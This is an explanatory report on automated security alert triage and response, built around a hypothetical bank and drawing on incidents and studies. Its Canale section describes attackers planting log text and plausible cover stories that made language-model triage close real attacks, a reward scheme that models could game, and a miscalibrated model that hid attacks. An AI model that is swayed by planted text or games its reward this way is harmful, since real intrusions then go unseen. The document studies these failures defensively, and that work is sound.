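Attackers appear to have used the management software of Stryker, an American medical technology firm, against it in this way on 11 March 2026. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, cites an unnamed source who said the attackers wiped thousands of devices with Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing company devices remotely. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 systems, and they are the only source for that figure. Intune is a general management tool, but a response platform can also have the power to wipe devices.

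CISA (2026) responded by urging organisations to limit the actions each administrative role can take and the devices it can act on. It also recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices, and for changes to scripts and permissions. At the bank, the account that removes servers from rotation shouldn't be able to delete models or edit playbooks. The load balancer should enforce the limit on removals itself, because an intruder who controlled the response platform could edit a limit written in the playbook.

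The Trivy attack is a reason to restrict scanners too. The malicious code ran wherever automated build systems used the scanner, and it stole credentials. Such an attacker would gain much less from a scanner that can read model files but not deployment passwords.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the value of stages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its program for Windows computers, and the computers that received it crashed. This is the best-known failure of security software, but it did not involve an automated response. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged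 to large organisations that provide essential services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of the program. The update required one part to examine a 21st piece of input, but the other supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing piece caused an error in the Windows kernel, which crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never tried to read it.

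CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing the crashed computers by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the affected program's usual installations were online again.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but the routine updates bypassed both protections. It has since begun sending these updates to successively larger groups, pausing to check for problems before each expansion, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

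The bank can release new scanning rules and playbooks the same way. If it tries a new rule on two servers for an hour, a faulty rule can take away at most 1% of the bank's capacity. An urgent rollback leaves less time for testing, but the bank can still restore two servers, check their answers for a few minutes, then continue in batches of 20.

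## How well do automated triage and response perform in tests?

During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's AI triage connected the right signals but ranked them too low for it to call anyone. One incident can't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many other attacks a deployed system has missed. Researchers can count the misses in a simulation because they plant every attack themselves.

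### Finding attacks within ten false positives a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 23 services running on 166 machines. It generates about 415,000 log events a day across 35 types of log. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, including the theft of model weights, an insider misusing emergency access, and someone running a program built from unreviewed code. It also includes harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers fixing faults at odd hours.

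The main measure is recall, the share of attacks found, within an alert budget of ten false positives a day. Without this limit, a detector that raises too many false alarms to be useful could score well. Simple rules that match known attack patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. At 20 minutes each, those would occupy about 193 analysts. When held to the alert budget, the same rules found none of the attacks.

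| Method | False positives a day at its normal setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Departures from each account's or machine's usual behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules adjusted to the company's normal activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, with rare ones counting more | 30 | 62% | 49% |
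| The same, using the adjusted rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk also shared between linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The last three methods keep a running risk score for each account or machine. Every signal has a weight that shrinks the more often its rule fires:

weight = signal's score / (1 + firings per day / 10)

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Suppose two rules both give a score of 0.6, but one fires once a day and the other 30 times. A signal from the first has a weight of 0.55, and a signal from the second has a weight of 0.15. Two signals from the rare rule raise the risk from zero to 0.79, above the 0.7 needed for an alert. The common rule would have to fire eight times on the same account to trigger one. Risk halves every six hours, so older signals count for less.

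The final method also passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, such as the laptop that an engineer logged in from. It doesn't pass risk through anything with more than 150 links, because a widely shared service would spread risk to almost everyone. When Canale removed the sharing and kept the signals the same, recall within the budget fell from 81% to 62% on attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 66% to 63% on attacks confined to one layer. At the bank, a stolen credential followed by a change to a server's configuration would leave traces in several layers.

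Linking depends on complete records. Without the inventory that connects people to their devices, one method raised 64% more false positives. When the simulated company became ten times larger, one strong method's recall within the budget dropped from 62% to 32%, because ten times as much harmless activity competed for the same ten places.

The budget figures are also slightly optimistic because each method's threshold was chosen using the correct answers. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the best method still found 71% of attacks, but it averaged 10.9 false positives a day and exceeded ten in three of seven simulations.

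### What the language model closed

In the next experiment, language models triaged the alerts before analysts saw them. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, plus context such as the employee's role and usual hours. The system closed any alert that the model judged harmless with at least 70% confidence. The detection system had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the test period.

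| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost | Share of all 73 attacks that analysts could still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 37% |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate further | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) | 41% |

The first two models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would save the bank's analysts nearly ten hours of work a day. But they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks, leaving nothing in the queue that would give an analyst a reason to look for them.

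The models had misjudged genuine records, because every event they cited was in the material they had received. Information about roles, hours and devices helped. Without it, the share of attacks that flash-lite's triage did not dismiss fell from 30% to 21%.

### When the attacker writes part of the log

An intruder can choose some of the text that a language model reads in a log, including program names, commands, and the reasons given in requests for emergency access. Canale told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, never as an instruction.

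That defence largely worked against text that tried to give the model orders. In matched tests with and without such text, the text caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. In a second test, another language model acted as the attacker, writing text, seeing the triage model's verdict, and trying again. The text that succeeded was a plausible cover story, such as authorised maintenance.

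Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text, and cover stories got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without added text, and cover stories got it to close 17% of the rest, all on the first attempt. Canale cites a separate study by Pandey and Bhujang with a similar result, in which misleading context worked on an AI-assisted SOC but direct commands failed.

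Telling a model to ignore commands doesn't protect it from false statements of fact. The bank's playbook could instead check such statements against a record the intruder can't edit. If a log entry mentions a maintenance ticket, the playbook can check whether the ticket exists and compare the approved work with what happened.

The simulated attacker saw each verdict, an advantage a real attacker might lack. An intruder at the bank would have to guess the verdict from whether they still had access. Trying repeatedly is also risky, since the models classified the activity as malicious in more than 80% of the attempts.

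### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then built a complete system in which a fixed policy, written as ordinary code, decides which alerts the model may close:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without passing through the model.
3. The model can close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident that the activity is harmless.

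The system also used the best detection method, with adjusted rules and shared risk. Across three simulations, it detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, which left 25 that the model could have hidden. Gemini 4 hid none of them and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts containing evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

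After the earlier result of no attacks lost out of 25, Gemini 4 hid four attacks in three new simulations. The earlier result was consistent with a true loss rate as high as one in nine. The attacker that used cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried against the complete system, again because other alerts remained. An eighth attack was lost without the attacker's help, when Gemini 4 gave a different verdict on the same alert.

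The policy explains only part of the good results. Without the limit on closing alerts, Gemini 4 would have hidden four of the attacks in the first three simulations. Better detection made a larger difference. In one simulation, analysts could see 37% of attacks when Gemini 4 triaged alerts from the simpler method and 67% when it worked within the complete system, with the same number of false positives. When Canale added closing limits to the simpler method with flash-lite, the limits recovered only six of the 17 lost attacks, so limits on the model will not make up for poor detection at the bank.

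The confidence requirement can fail completely. Canale also trained a small model that the bank could run on its own servers. Its training examples all had 90% confidence, so it gave 90% for every answer and always met the requirement. The model hid 15 of the 25 attacks. A rule based on the detection system's risk score still works here, because the model cannot affect that score.

Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, usually made results worse. The reward was 1 for closing a false positive and −1 for closing an attack. The reward for sending an alert to a person was 0 if it was false and 0.5 if it was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model could maximise its reward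 while closing alerts with a 39% chance of being attacks.

After extra training, the models from six runs wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attack types, up from 36%. The reward may plausibly explain the increase, but raising the penalty for closing an attack alert had mixed effects. Longer training on labelled examples cut the figure to 13%.

Unfamiliar attacks were also the complete system's greatest weakness. It found 88% of attacks of the types used to adjust its rules, but 17% of other attacks. Most of that drop occurred during detection, before the model received any data.

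### Why faster containment was not better

The response experiment used the 73 attacks from the first triage test. In one arrangement, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the system isolated the affected account or machine as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person.

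| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Alerts for people to review | 76 a day | 6 a day |
| Automatic actions | none | 16 a day, about 2 of them wrongful |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster but stopped 15 fewer attacks. The median times cover only the attacks that each arrangement contained, so the automatic median leaves out attacks that the model dismissed. For the bank, containing an intruder after half an hour is usually better than never containing them.

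Twenty minutes can still matter, since the agents inside Hugging Face took half an hour to go from controlling servers to reading 136 production keys. But the experiment automated both acting on alerts that look malicious and closing those that look harmless, and the second hides attacks. The bank could isolate machines automatically and still have people review the alerts the model would close. Canale did not test that arrangement, or automatic containment with the complete system.

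One of the wrongful actions isolated an engineer who was responding to an incident. Requiring 95% confidence only reduced wrongful actions to 1.3 of the 14 actions taken each day. Wrongful actions would probably make up a much larger share at a real company, because this simulation has about 49 attacks a day. Suppose the bank has one attack a week and the same amount of harmless activity as in the simulation. At the experiment's rates, automatic containment would stop about one real attack a month and wrongly isolate someone or something about 60 times a month.

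The figures for human review are optimistic too. The simulated reviewers have a realistic delay, but Canale doesn't mention any chance that they make a wrong decision, as real analysts sometimes do. The 76 alerts a day are also slightly more than the bank's three analysts can review at 20 minutes per alert.

### From the simulation to real logs

One person, Canale, designed the attacks, the harmless events and the detection rules, and also wrote the design essay whose claims the study tests. The code is public, so others can repeat the work, but the simulated company may suit these methods in ways its designer did not notice. Canale acknowledges one advantage, which is that every system keeps logs and the records linking them are complete.

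The results on real logs were much worse. One test used 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), during which a team of authorised testers attacked the network. When limited to 100 false positives a day, the methods detected the testers only once. Another test used recordings from a single computer, prepared for the US defence research agency DARPA. The risk-sharing method found all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day. When limited to ten false positives a day, none of the methods found any of the attacks. Each test used a single log, which gave the methods little to link, so the results show how they perform without their main advantage.

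*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reports far better results on the LANL data. The system summarises the pattern of logins around a suspicious computer, and a model trained by reinforcement learning decides what to investigate. A language model then explains the recommendation to an analyst. On eight days of data not used in training, the system found 87% of the testers' labelled activity, and 91% of what it flagged was real.

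These percentages don't contradict Canale's result, because the two studies measured different things. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged items that were real, which depends on how many harmless cases the test included. They don't report the number of false positives per day, so the bank couldn't tell whether the system would fit its alert budget. The system also starts an investigation only when one computer makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds, so an intruder who logs in more slowly might never trigger it.

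The paper's abstract gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, but the detailed timings stop when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, before anyone has read it. About 2.3 of the 6.3 seconds are the wait for the first alert. The test supplied ten logins a second, so 25 logins take about that long to arrive, however fast the software is.

The evidence for two other prototypes is narrower. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), a language model could investigate an attack and request a network block. Ordinary code carried out the request only if the model's report had the required fields and the action was permitted. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that proposes several explanations for an alert, discards those that don't fit a map of the network, and ranks the possible responses.

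| System | What the researchers measured | What they proposed or only demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL-RL | Detection on recorded logins; time to a recommendation | Trying each action on a copy of the network first; automatic reversal; different approval rules for different actions |
| PocketAgents | 18 simulated attacks, 13 of them contained | Checking before each block that the target appears in the logs; agents for other stages of an attack |
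| AgentSOC | One worked example, completed in 0.5 seconds on an invented network of 50 nodes | Carrying out responses automatically and learning from the results |

Of the three, only PocketAgents was tested through to a completed response. In the 13 successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model began investigating, and the attack stopped at the first computer. In four of the other five trials, the model wrote an analysis but left out the required report, so the code took no action. In the fifth, the model concluded that it had not confirmed an attack. Each of the five failed trials ended with seven infected computers and four stolen files.

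Rejecting a malformed report is safer than guessing its intended content, but the bank's playbook should then alert a person, because an attack may be continuing. Results also depended on the model, with GPT-5.2 containing all six of its attacks and the older GPT-4o-mini containing two of six. Every trial was an attack, so Barbieri and colleagues could not measure how often the agents would block something harmless.

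AgentSOC's worked example ranks actions with the formula 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact. Isolating a finance employee's computer at a bank ranked first, with a score of 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.60. The system had rejected a harmless explanation because the network map showed no scheduled job linked to that employee. If the map were out of date, a legitimate new scheduled job would look equally suspicious. Roy and Singh present the prototype as a trial of the reasoning steps, not as a system ready to deploy.

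### Plans for 200 real incidents

Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, used real cases, 200 closed incidents from the SOC of an unnamed financial institution. Two language models read anonymised records of each incident and proposed a response plan, but carried nothing out. They could choose from a catalogue of five actions:

- collect forensic evidence
- isolate a machine
- reset administrator credentials
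- block an outside address
- restore a machine to service

The test's rules required approval before isolating or restoring a machine. Each model planned every incident twice, once with the rules in its instructions and once without, which produced 800 plans.

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the instructions | Plans that broke a rule, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
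| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model slightly more compliant and the other much less compliant. The study did not establish why. Claude's rate stayed near 87% when the researchers repeated the experiment three times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bank that writes its approval rules into a model's instructions can't assume they help, and should measure their effect again whenever it changes the model or the wording.

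A rule-based checker, written in ordinary code, then removed every action that lacked a required approval on record. It removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and changed 56% of the plans. Unlike the written instructions, it had the same effect on both models.

Some of the 466 removed actions may have been justified. The checker looked for a record of approval, but the public data do not include the institution's own approval logs. A manager may also have agreed to an action by phone. Restoring a machine is a normal step once an incident is over, so a proposal to do it could be sensible even if nobody had approved it yet. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study does not show which ones would have worked.

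Barbieri and colleagues also report that the removals never reduced a plan's overlap with what the human analysts had done. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because removing actions that the analysts never took could not reduce the overlap. The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that do not appear in the analysts' records for the same incidents, and the checker removed exactly the same number of each.

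The researchers counted no rule violations in the analysts' own plans, but they inferred approvals from the type of task, not from approval logs. So this result doesn't prove that the analysts always asked for approval first.

The checker can also keep an unapproved action in the plan and mark it for a person to decide. This preserves good suggestions but gives analysts more proposals to read. It suits the bank better than silent removal, because analysts can't approve a proposed isolation they never see. The incidents tested only the approval rules. They never triggered two other rules, one requiring evidence collection before a restoration and one requiring containment after a particular kind of remote access.

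### Judging a system already in use

Security companies sell such tools, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues observe that commercial use has outpaced peer-reviewed testing. Roy and Singh describe Microsoft Security Copilot, one of the best-known products, as a tool that gives advice and leaves decisions to people. Hugging Face's experience provides evidence from a deployed system, but from only one intrusion.

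A vendor's claim that its product removes 90% of false positives may be accurate but is weak evidence of safety. The same figure would apply to Gemini 4 in Canale's first triage test, where the model also hid 31% of the detected attacks. The bank should ask how many real attacks the product dismissed, who chose the test cases, and whether they included types of attack that the developers had not prepared for.

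The bank can also run the product for a trial period without letting it close alerts, while analysts review every alert as usual. Real attacks will probably be too rare to show what share of them the product would dismiss, so the bank would have to plant harmless imitations, including some with false innocent explanations in the logs. To be 95% confident that the product would dismiss fewer than 1% of attacks, the bank would need about 300 imitations with none dismissed.

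## How well do people review security alerts and proposed actions?

In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) explains that this is common, because most SOCs don't trust tools that raise many false alarms to act without a person.

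Analysts can start to ignore a system that often raises false alarms, which is called alert fatigue. They can also accept a system's recommendations without adequate checking because it is usually right, which is called automation bias.

Dismissing alerts and approving proposed actions without checking them can both seem reasonable from day to day. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts that one security operations centre received over four years. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite the study's finding that only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An analyst who closed every alert unread would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Similarly, if software proposes the right action 99 times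 in 100, someone who approves everything will be right 99% of the time. Both would miss the exceptions that reviewers are employed to catch.

### Why analysts distrust alerts

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Eighteen agreed that detection and early analysis need a person. The 99% false alarm rate in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent reported the same rate, with one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 real threats in 200 alerts.

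Many of these alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because the same words can form part of an attack on a database. Another team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

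If the bank made an authorised model update and nobody recorded it, the resulting alert would be a benign trigger. The hash check would be working correctly, so making it less sensitive would be a mistake. The bank should instead have the deployment system record each new hash automatically.

Outsourced SOCs have a further reason to raise false alarms. Interviewees said that analysts at these SOCs report almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. If the bank hires such a company to cover nights, it may find a long list of doubtful alerts each morning.

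The interviews show why analysts lose trust, but they don't measure how many attacks analysts miss as a result. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring the share of alerts that nobody decides on and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The bank could track both.

Some of the evidence that false alarms slow people down comes from hospitals. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and other studies in which frequent false alarms slowed the response to real events. The same effect is plausible in a security operations center, but its size could be very different.

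### What studies of analysts and AI have found

The longest study of analysts using a language model at work is somewhat reassuring about automation bias. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 volunteers at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and improve their writing, and made the important decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

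That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. It would often have lacked the information to judge an alert, so the analysts had little reason to ask it to. The researchers also didn't test whether the model's answers were correct or whether analysts believed wrong ones. Analysts could rely much more on a tool connected to the bank's logs.

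People also make mistakes without AI advice. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a security problem. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* reports that 83% of the decisions were correct, but the employees could rarely justify them correctly. Whether 83% is a good score depends on how many of the alarms indicated a problem, since someone who called every alarm false would score well if most were harmless. The poor justifications matter for the bank because a reviewer who is right for the wrong reason may fail on the next case.

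*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how the information displayed affects decisions. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, tried to identify types of attack from network alerts. In one condition, they saw all the available data about an alert. In another, they saw only the data that an AI assistant had selected as relevant. Both displays included AI-generated evidence for and against each type of attack.

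| | All data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 34 of 52 (65%) | 45 of 52 (87%) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds |
| Correct on harmless traffic that the AI mistook for an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions came from the alerts in the last row. Every participant got these wrong when shown all the data. This could be automation bias, because the AI's analysis had pointed to the wrong answer. But the alerts were also chosen to be difficult, and nobody judged them without the AI's evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of difficulty.

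A third condition let participants switch between the selected data and all of it, and accuracy fell back to 65%. The extra choice may have confused them, or they may have been tired, since this condition always came last. The experiment supports giving beginners a short, relevant display, but it provides much less evidence about experienced analysts.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but reports no results from it. The paper leaves the study for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval, although parts of the description read as if participants had already been recruited.

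The results that the paper does report come from fixed rules standing in for analysts. One rule represents an analyst misled by a poor display, who investigates an alert only if the software gives at least a 70% chance of an attack. Another represents an analyst with a better display, who investigates at about 9%. That threshold comes from assuming that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

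threshold = 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.09

With one detection model, switching from the first rule to the second cut missed attacks from 27,509 to 77 but raised false positives from 7,681 to 18,007. Most of the improvement comes from choosing a much lower threshold, and there is no evidence that a better display would lead real analysts to adopt that threshold. The simulation also doesn't account for analysts getting tired of false positives.

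### Adjusting alerts to a reviewer's workload

Conklin and colleagues propose showing reviewers fewer alerts when they are busy. Their example is a submarine, where a sailor who operates combat systems also watches a security display covering nearly a thousand devices. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from the vessel's own data. For example, tracking more than 15 nearby contacts, such as ships, would count as a high workload. The system would hold back low-value alerts when the workload was high. It would show more alerts when the submarine was communicating with the outside world and an intrusion was more likely.

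The bank could make a similar estimate from the number of open incidents and how long an analyst has been on shift. But Conklin and colleagues have no data from human reviewers, and they call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Their design's workload estimate includes the number of alerts, which they warn elsewhere in the paper that an attacker may be able to influence. An intruder who triggered many alerts might therefore get the system to hide some of the evidence against them.

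The paper cites three figures to show the scale of alert fatigue: an average of 4,484 alerts a day per SOC, of which teams cannot deal with 67%, and a false-positive figure of 83%. All three come from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023). Vectra, which sells threat-detection products, commissioned the survey of 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The figures are the analysts' own estimates, not counts from logs.

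It is also unclear what the 83% measures. The report describes it as the share of alerts that are false positives, but Vectra AI's press release, *Research Reveals Significant Disconnect* (2023), describes it as the share of analysts who say their alerts are false positives. The difference affects the report's claim that manual triage costs US organisations $3.3 billion a year, because the calculation behind it treats 83% of triage time as wasted.

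The volume figures also imply very quick reviews. A team that dealt with 33% of 4,484 daily alerts would handle about 1,480 a day. The analysts reported spending 2.7 hours a day on triage, so a team of ten would have just over a minute per alert. Either the estimates are inconsistent or analysts close most alerts after a very brief look.

### How a queue forms

The bank's capacity of 72 alerts a day assumes that all three analysts work every day and do nothing but triage:

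daily capacity = analysts × minutes available / minutes per alert = 3 × 480 / 20 = 72

If they had only 2.7 hours a day for triage, like the analysts in Vectra's survey, they could review just 24.

When analysts work matters as much as how many hours they work. Suppose they work from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and spend all that time on triage, while alerts arrive evenly day and night. Suppose also that the queue is empty when they leave on the first Friday.

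| Alerts a day | Alerts a week, against a capacity of 360 | Waiting at 09:00 on Monday | When the weekend queue clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 168 | 64 | Monday, 17:00 |
| 48 | 336 | 128 | Thursday, 17:00 |
| 72 | 504 | 192 | Never; it grows by 144 a week |

At 48 alerts a day, the team can get through a week's alerts within the week, but it has a backlog for most of that time. If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, an alert raised at 09:00 on Monday waits until after 15:00 on Tuesday. The bank should therefore sort the queue by severity and start the most serious cases immediately.

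With 72 alerts a day, the analysts could keep up only by cutting the average review from 20 minutes to about 14, which might make them miss more attacks. Otherwise the queue would keep growing, and they might never review some alerts.

Limiting the queue helps only if the bank doesn't discard real attacks along with the false alarms. The safest ways to shorten the queue are to fix the causes of benign triggers and to group alerts about the same event. If an update gives all 200 servers the same unexpected hash, an analyst should see one case listing all 200. Letting a language model close alerts is riskier because it can hide real attacks, as happened in Canale's tests.

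If there are still too many alerts, the bank can raise the threshold for sending one to an analyst. It should store the alerts below the threshold as "not reviewed" and regularly check a random sample. Marking them "closed" would hide the shortage of staff and make it harder to find an early warning after an attack.

### Designing an approval screen

For an approval to provide any protection, the reviewer must be able to notice a bad proposal and have time to reject it. Suppose software proposes rolling back the model on server 83. The approval screen could work as follows:

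1. It identifies the server and shows the failed hash check, the recent logins, and any approved change request, with links to the original records.
2. The analyst chooses "probably an attack", "probably harmless" or "not enough information".
3. The screen then shows the proposed action, its effect on customers, and how to undo it.
4. The analyst approves or rejects the action, or asks for more information, and gives a short reason.

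An analyst's approval should apply only to the server, action and model version the analyst reviewed, and should expire if the evidence changes. Otherwise, an intruder or faulty playbook could use it for something the analyst never considered.

Showing the evidence first lets analysts form an opinion before they see the software's recommendation. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh and colleagues recommend giving analysts evidence instead of recommendations during investigations. They also cite research in which delaying AI advice reduced over-reliance, but warn that the delay can lead people to ignore good advice. The ContextBuddy experiment doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs that risk, because no participant received a recommendation. The delay is easiest to justify for actions that could cause serious damage, because that damage would matter far more than a minute's delay.

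Asking analysts for a reason could reveal the problem that Moosmann and colleagues found, in which people made the right decision but couldn't justify it. The analyst should have to cite a record, such as a login or a change request. If "looks suspicious" were enough, analysts would soon enter it without thinking. Kersten (2023) describes a similar danger with playbooks, which in some outsourced SOCs reduce junior analysts to following a fixed procedure for each type of alert.

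### Testing the reviewers

The bank can insert known test cases among the real ones to learn whether its reviewers still pay attention. Some should imitate attacks, to measure alert fatigue by checking whether analysts close them. Others should propose a harmful action, such as isolating a healthy server, to measure automation bias by checking whether analysts approve it. The response system must detect these tests and block the proposed action, but analysts should learn that a case was a test only after they decide.

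Conklin and colleagues include regular forced reviews in their design, citing research outside security in which people became complacent more easily when automation was consistently reliable and when they had several tasks to manage. Occasional errors that reviewers know to expect might keep them alert, but Conklin and colleagues did not test this.

One test a day would take 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the three analysts' time. Sixty tests would measure their detection rate precisely enough to reveal a serious problem. If they caught 54, their true detection rate would probably be between 80% and 95%, as long as the tests resembled real attacks.

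Comparing two screen designs takes longer. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90%, the bank would need about 200 tests of each design, which would take more than a year at one test a day. Several banks could get an answer sooner by using the same tests and combining their results.

### Second approvers, nights and weekends

A second approver protects against an insider or a stolen account, provided the attacker doesn't control both people's credentials. How well the second approver catches honest mistakes depends on whether both people make the same ones. Suppose each analyst wrongly approves 10% of harmful proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1%. But if the information on the screen misleads both analysts, the second won't catch the first one's mistake. In the ContextBuddy experiment, all 13 participants misjudged the misleading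 alerts when they saw all the data, so any two of them would have agreed on a wrong answer.

The second approver should therefore check the original records before seeing the first approver's decision. For a rollback, an analyst could investigate the alert while an engineer confirms that the replacement model is the right version, so that neither repeats the other's work.

Two approvals are harder to get at night. If each analyst has a 90% chance of answering a call within ten minutes, the chance that two particular analysts both answer is 81%. Calling three analysts and accepting the first two who answer raises the chance to 97%, but wakes all three. The bank should require two approvals only for actions that could do serious harm and let one person approve the rest.

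Serious alerts can also go unanswered outside working hours. When the agents inside Hugging Face gained administrator rights on a Saturday night, the alerting system didn't call the person on duty.

Having one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. To cover holidays and illness, the bank would need at least five. With three, it can keep its weekday shifts and put each analyst on call one week in three. The system should call that analyst only for serious alerts, such as a hash mismatch on a running server or any use of a planted false credential. If the analyst doesn't answer within ten minutes, the system should call the next person.

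Even this rota could cause fatigue if the system wakes people too often. An analyst who has spent half the night on an incident should not have to approve major changes the next morning, so the bank needs someone who can take over. The bank should also count how many night calls turn out to be harmless and fix the most common causes of those calls first.

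## Which actions should wait for a person?

The bank has to decide for each automated action whether it needs approval. Analysts would spend their nights answering calls about single servers if every action needed it, but with no approvals at all, one faulty rule could shut out every customer overnight before anyone noticed. The bank can also involve people in more than one way.

### Approval, veto and later review

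With prior approval, which is what human-in-the-loop usually means, the software proposes an action and takes it only after a person agrees. With a veto, it announces the action, waits for a set time, and goes ahead unless someone objects. With later review, it acts immediately, and a person then decides whether to reverse the action.

The difference matters most when nobody responds. Suppose that at 03:00 on a Sunday a playbook reaches the step of isolating server 83, and the analyst on call has silenced their phone. Under prior approval, the server keeps serving customers until the analyst wakes up. Under a 15-minute veto, the playbook isolates it at 03:15. Under later review, the playbook isolates it at 03:00 and the analyst reviews the action in the morning.

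An intruder who blocks messages to the analyst can stop any action that needs approval, and can make any action that relies on a veto go ahead without a human check. The playbook should confirm that each message arrived and call someone else if it didn't. Reviewing an action afterward depends less on the message arriving, but it protects the bank only if the action can be undone. If the software deletes the wrong file on Saturday, an analyst who finds out on Monday can't get it back without another copy.

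### The arguments for speed and for approval

The main reason to let software act alone is that an intruder can do lasting damage before anyone reads the alert. The agents inside Hugging Face took half an hour to reach the production keys, about as long as containment with human review typically took in Canale's simulation. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn that incidents started by AI can move at "faster-than-human speeds", which makes containing them more important.

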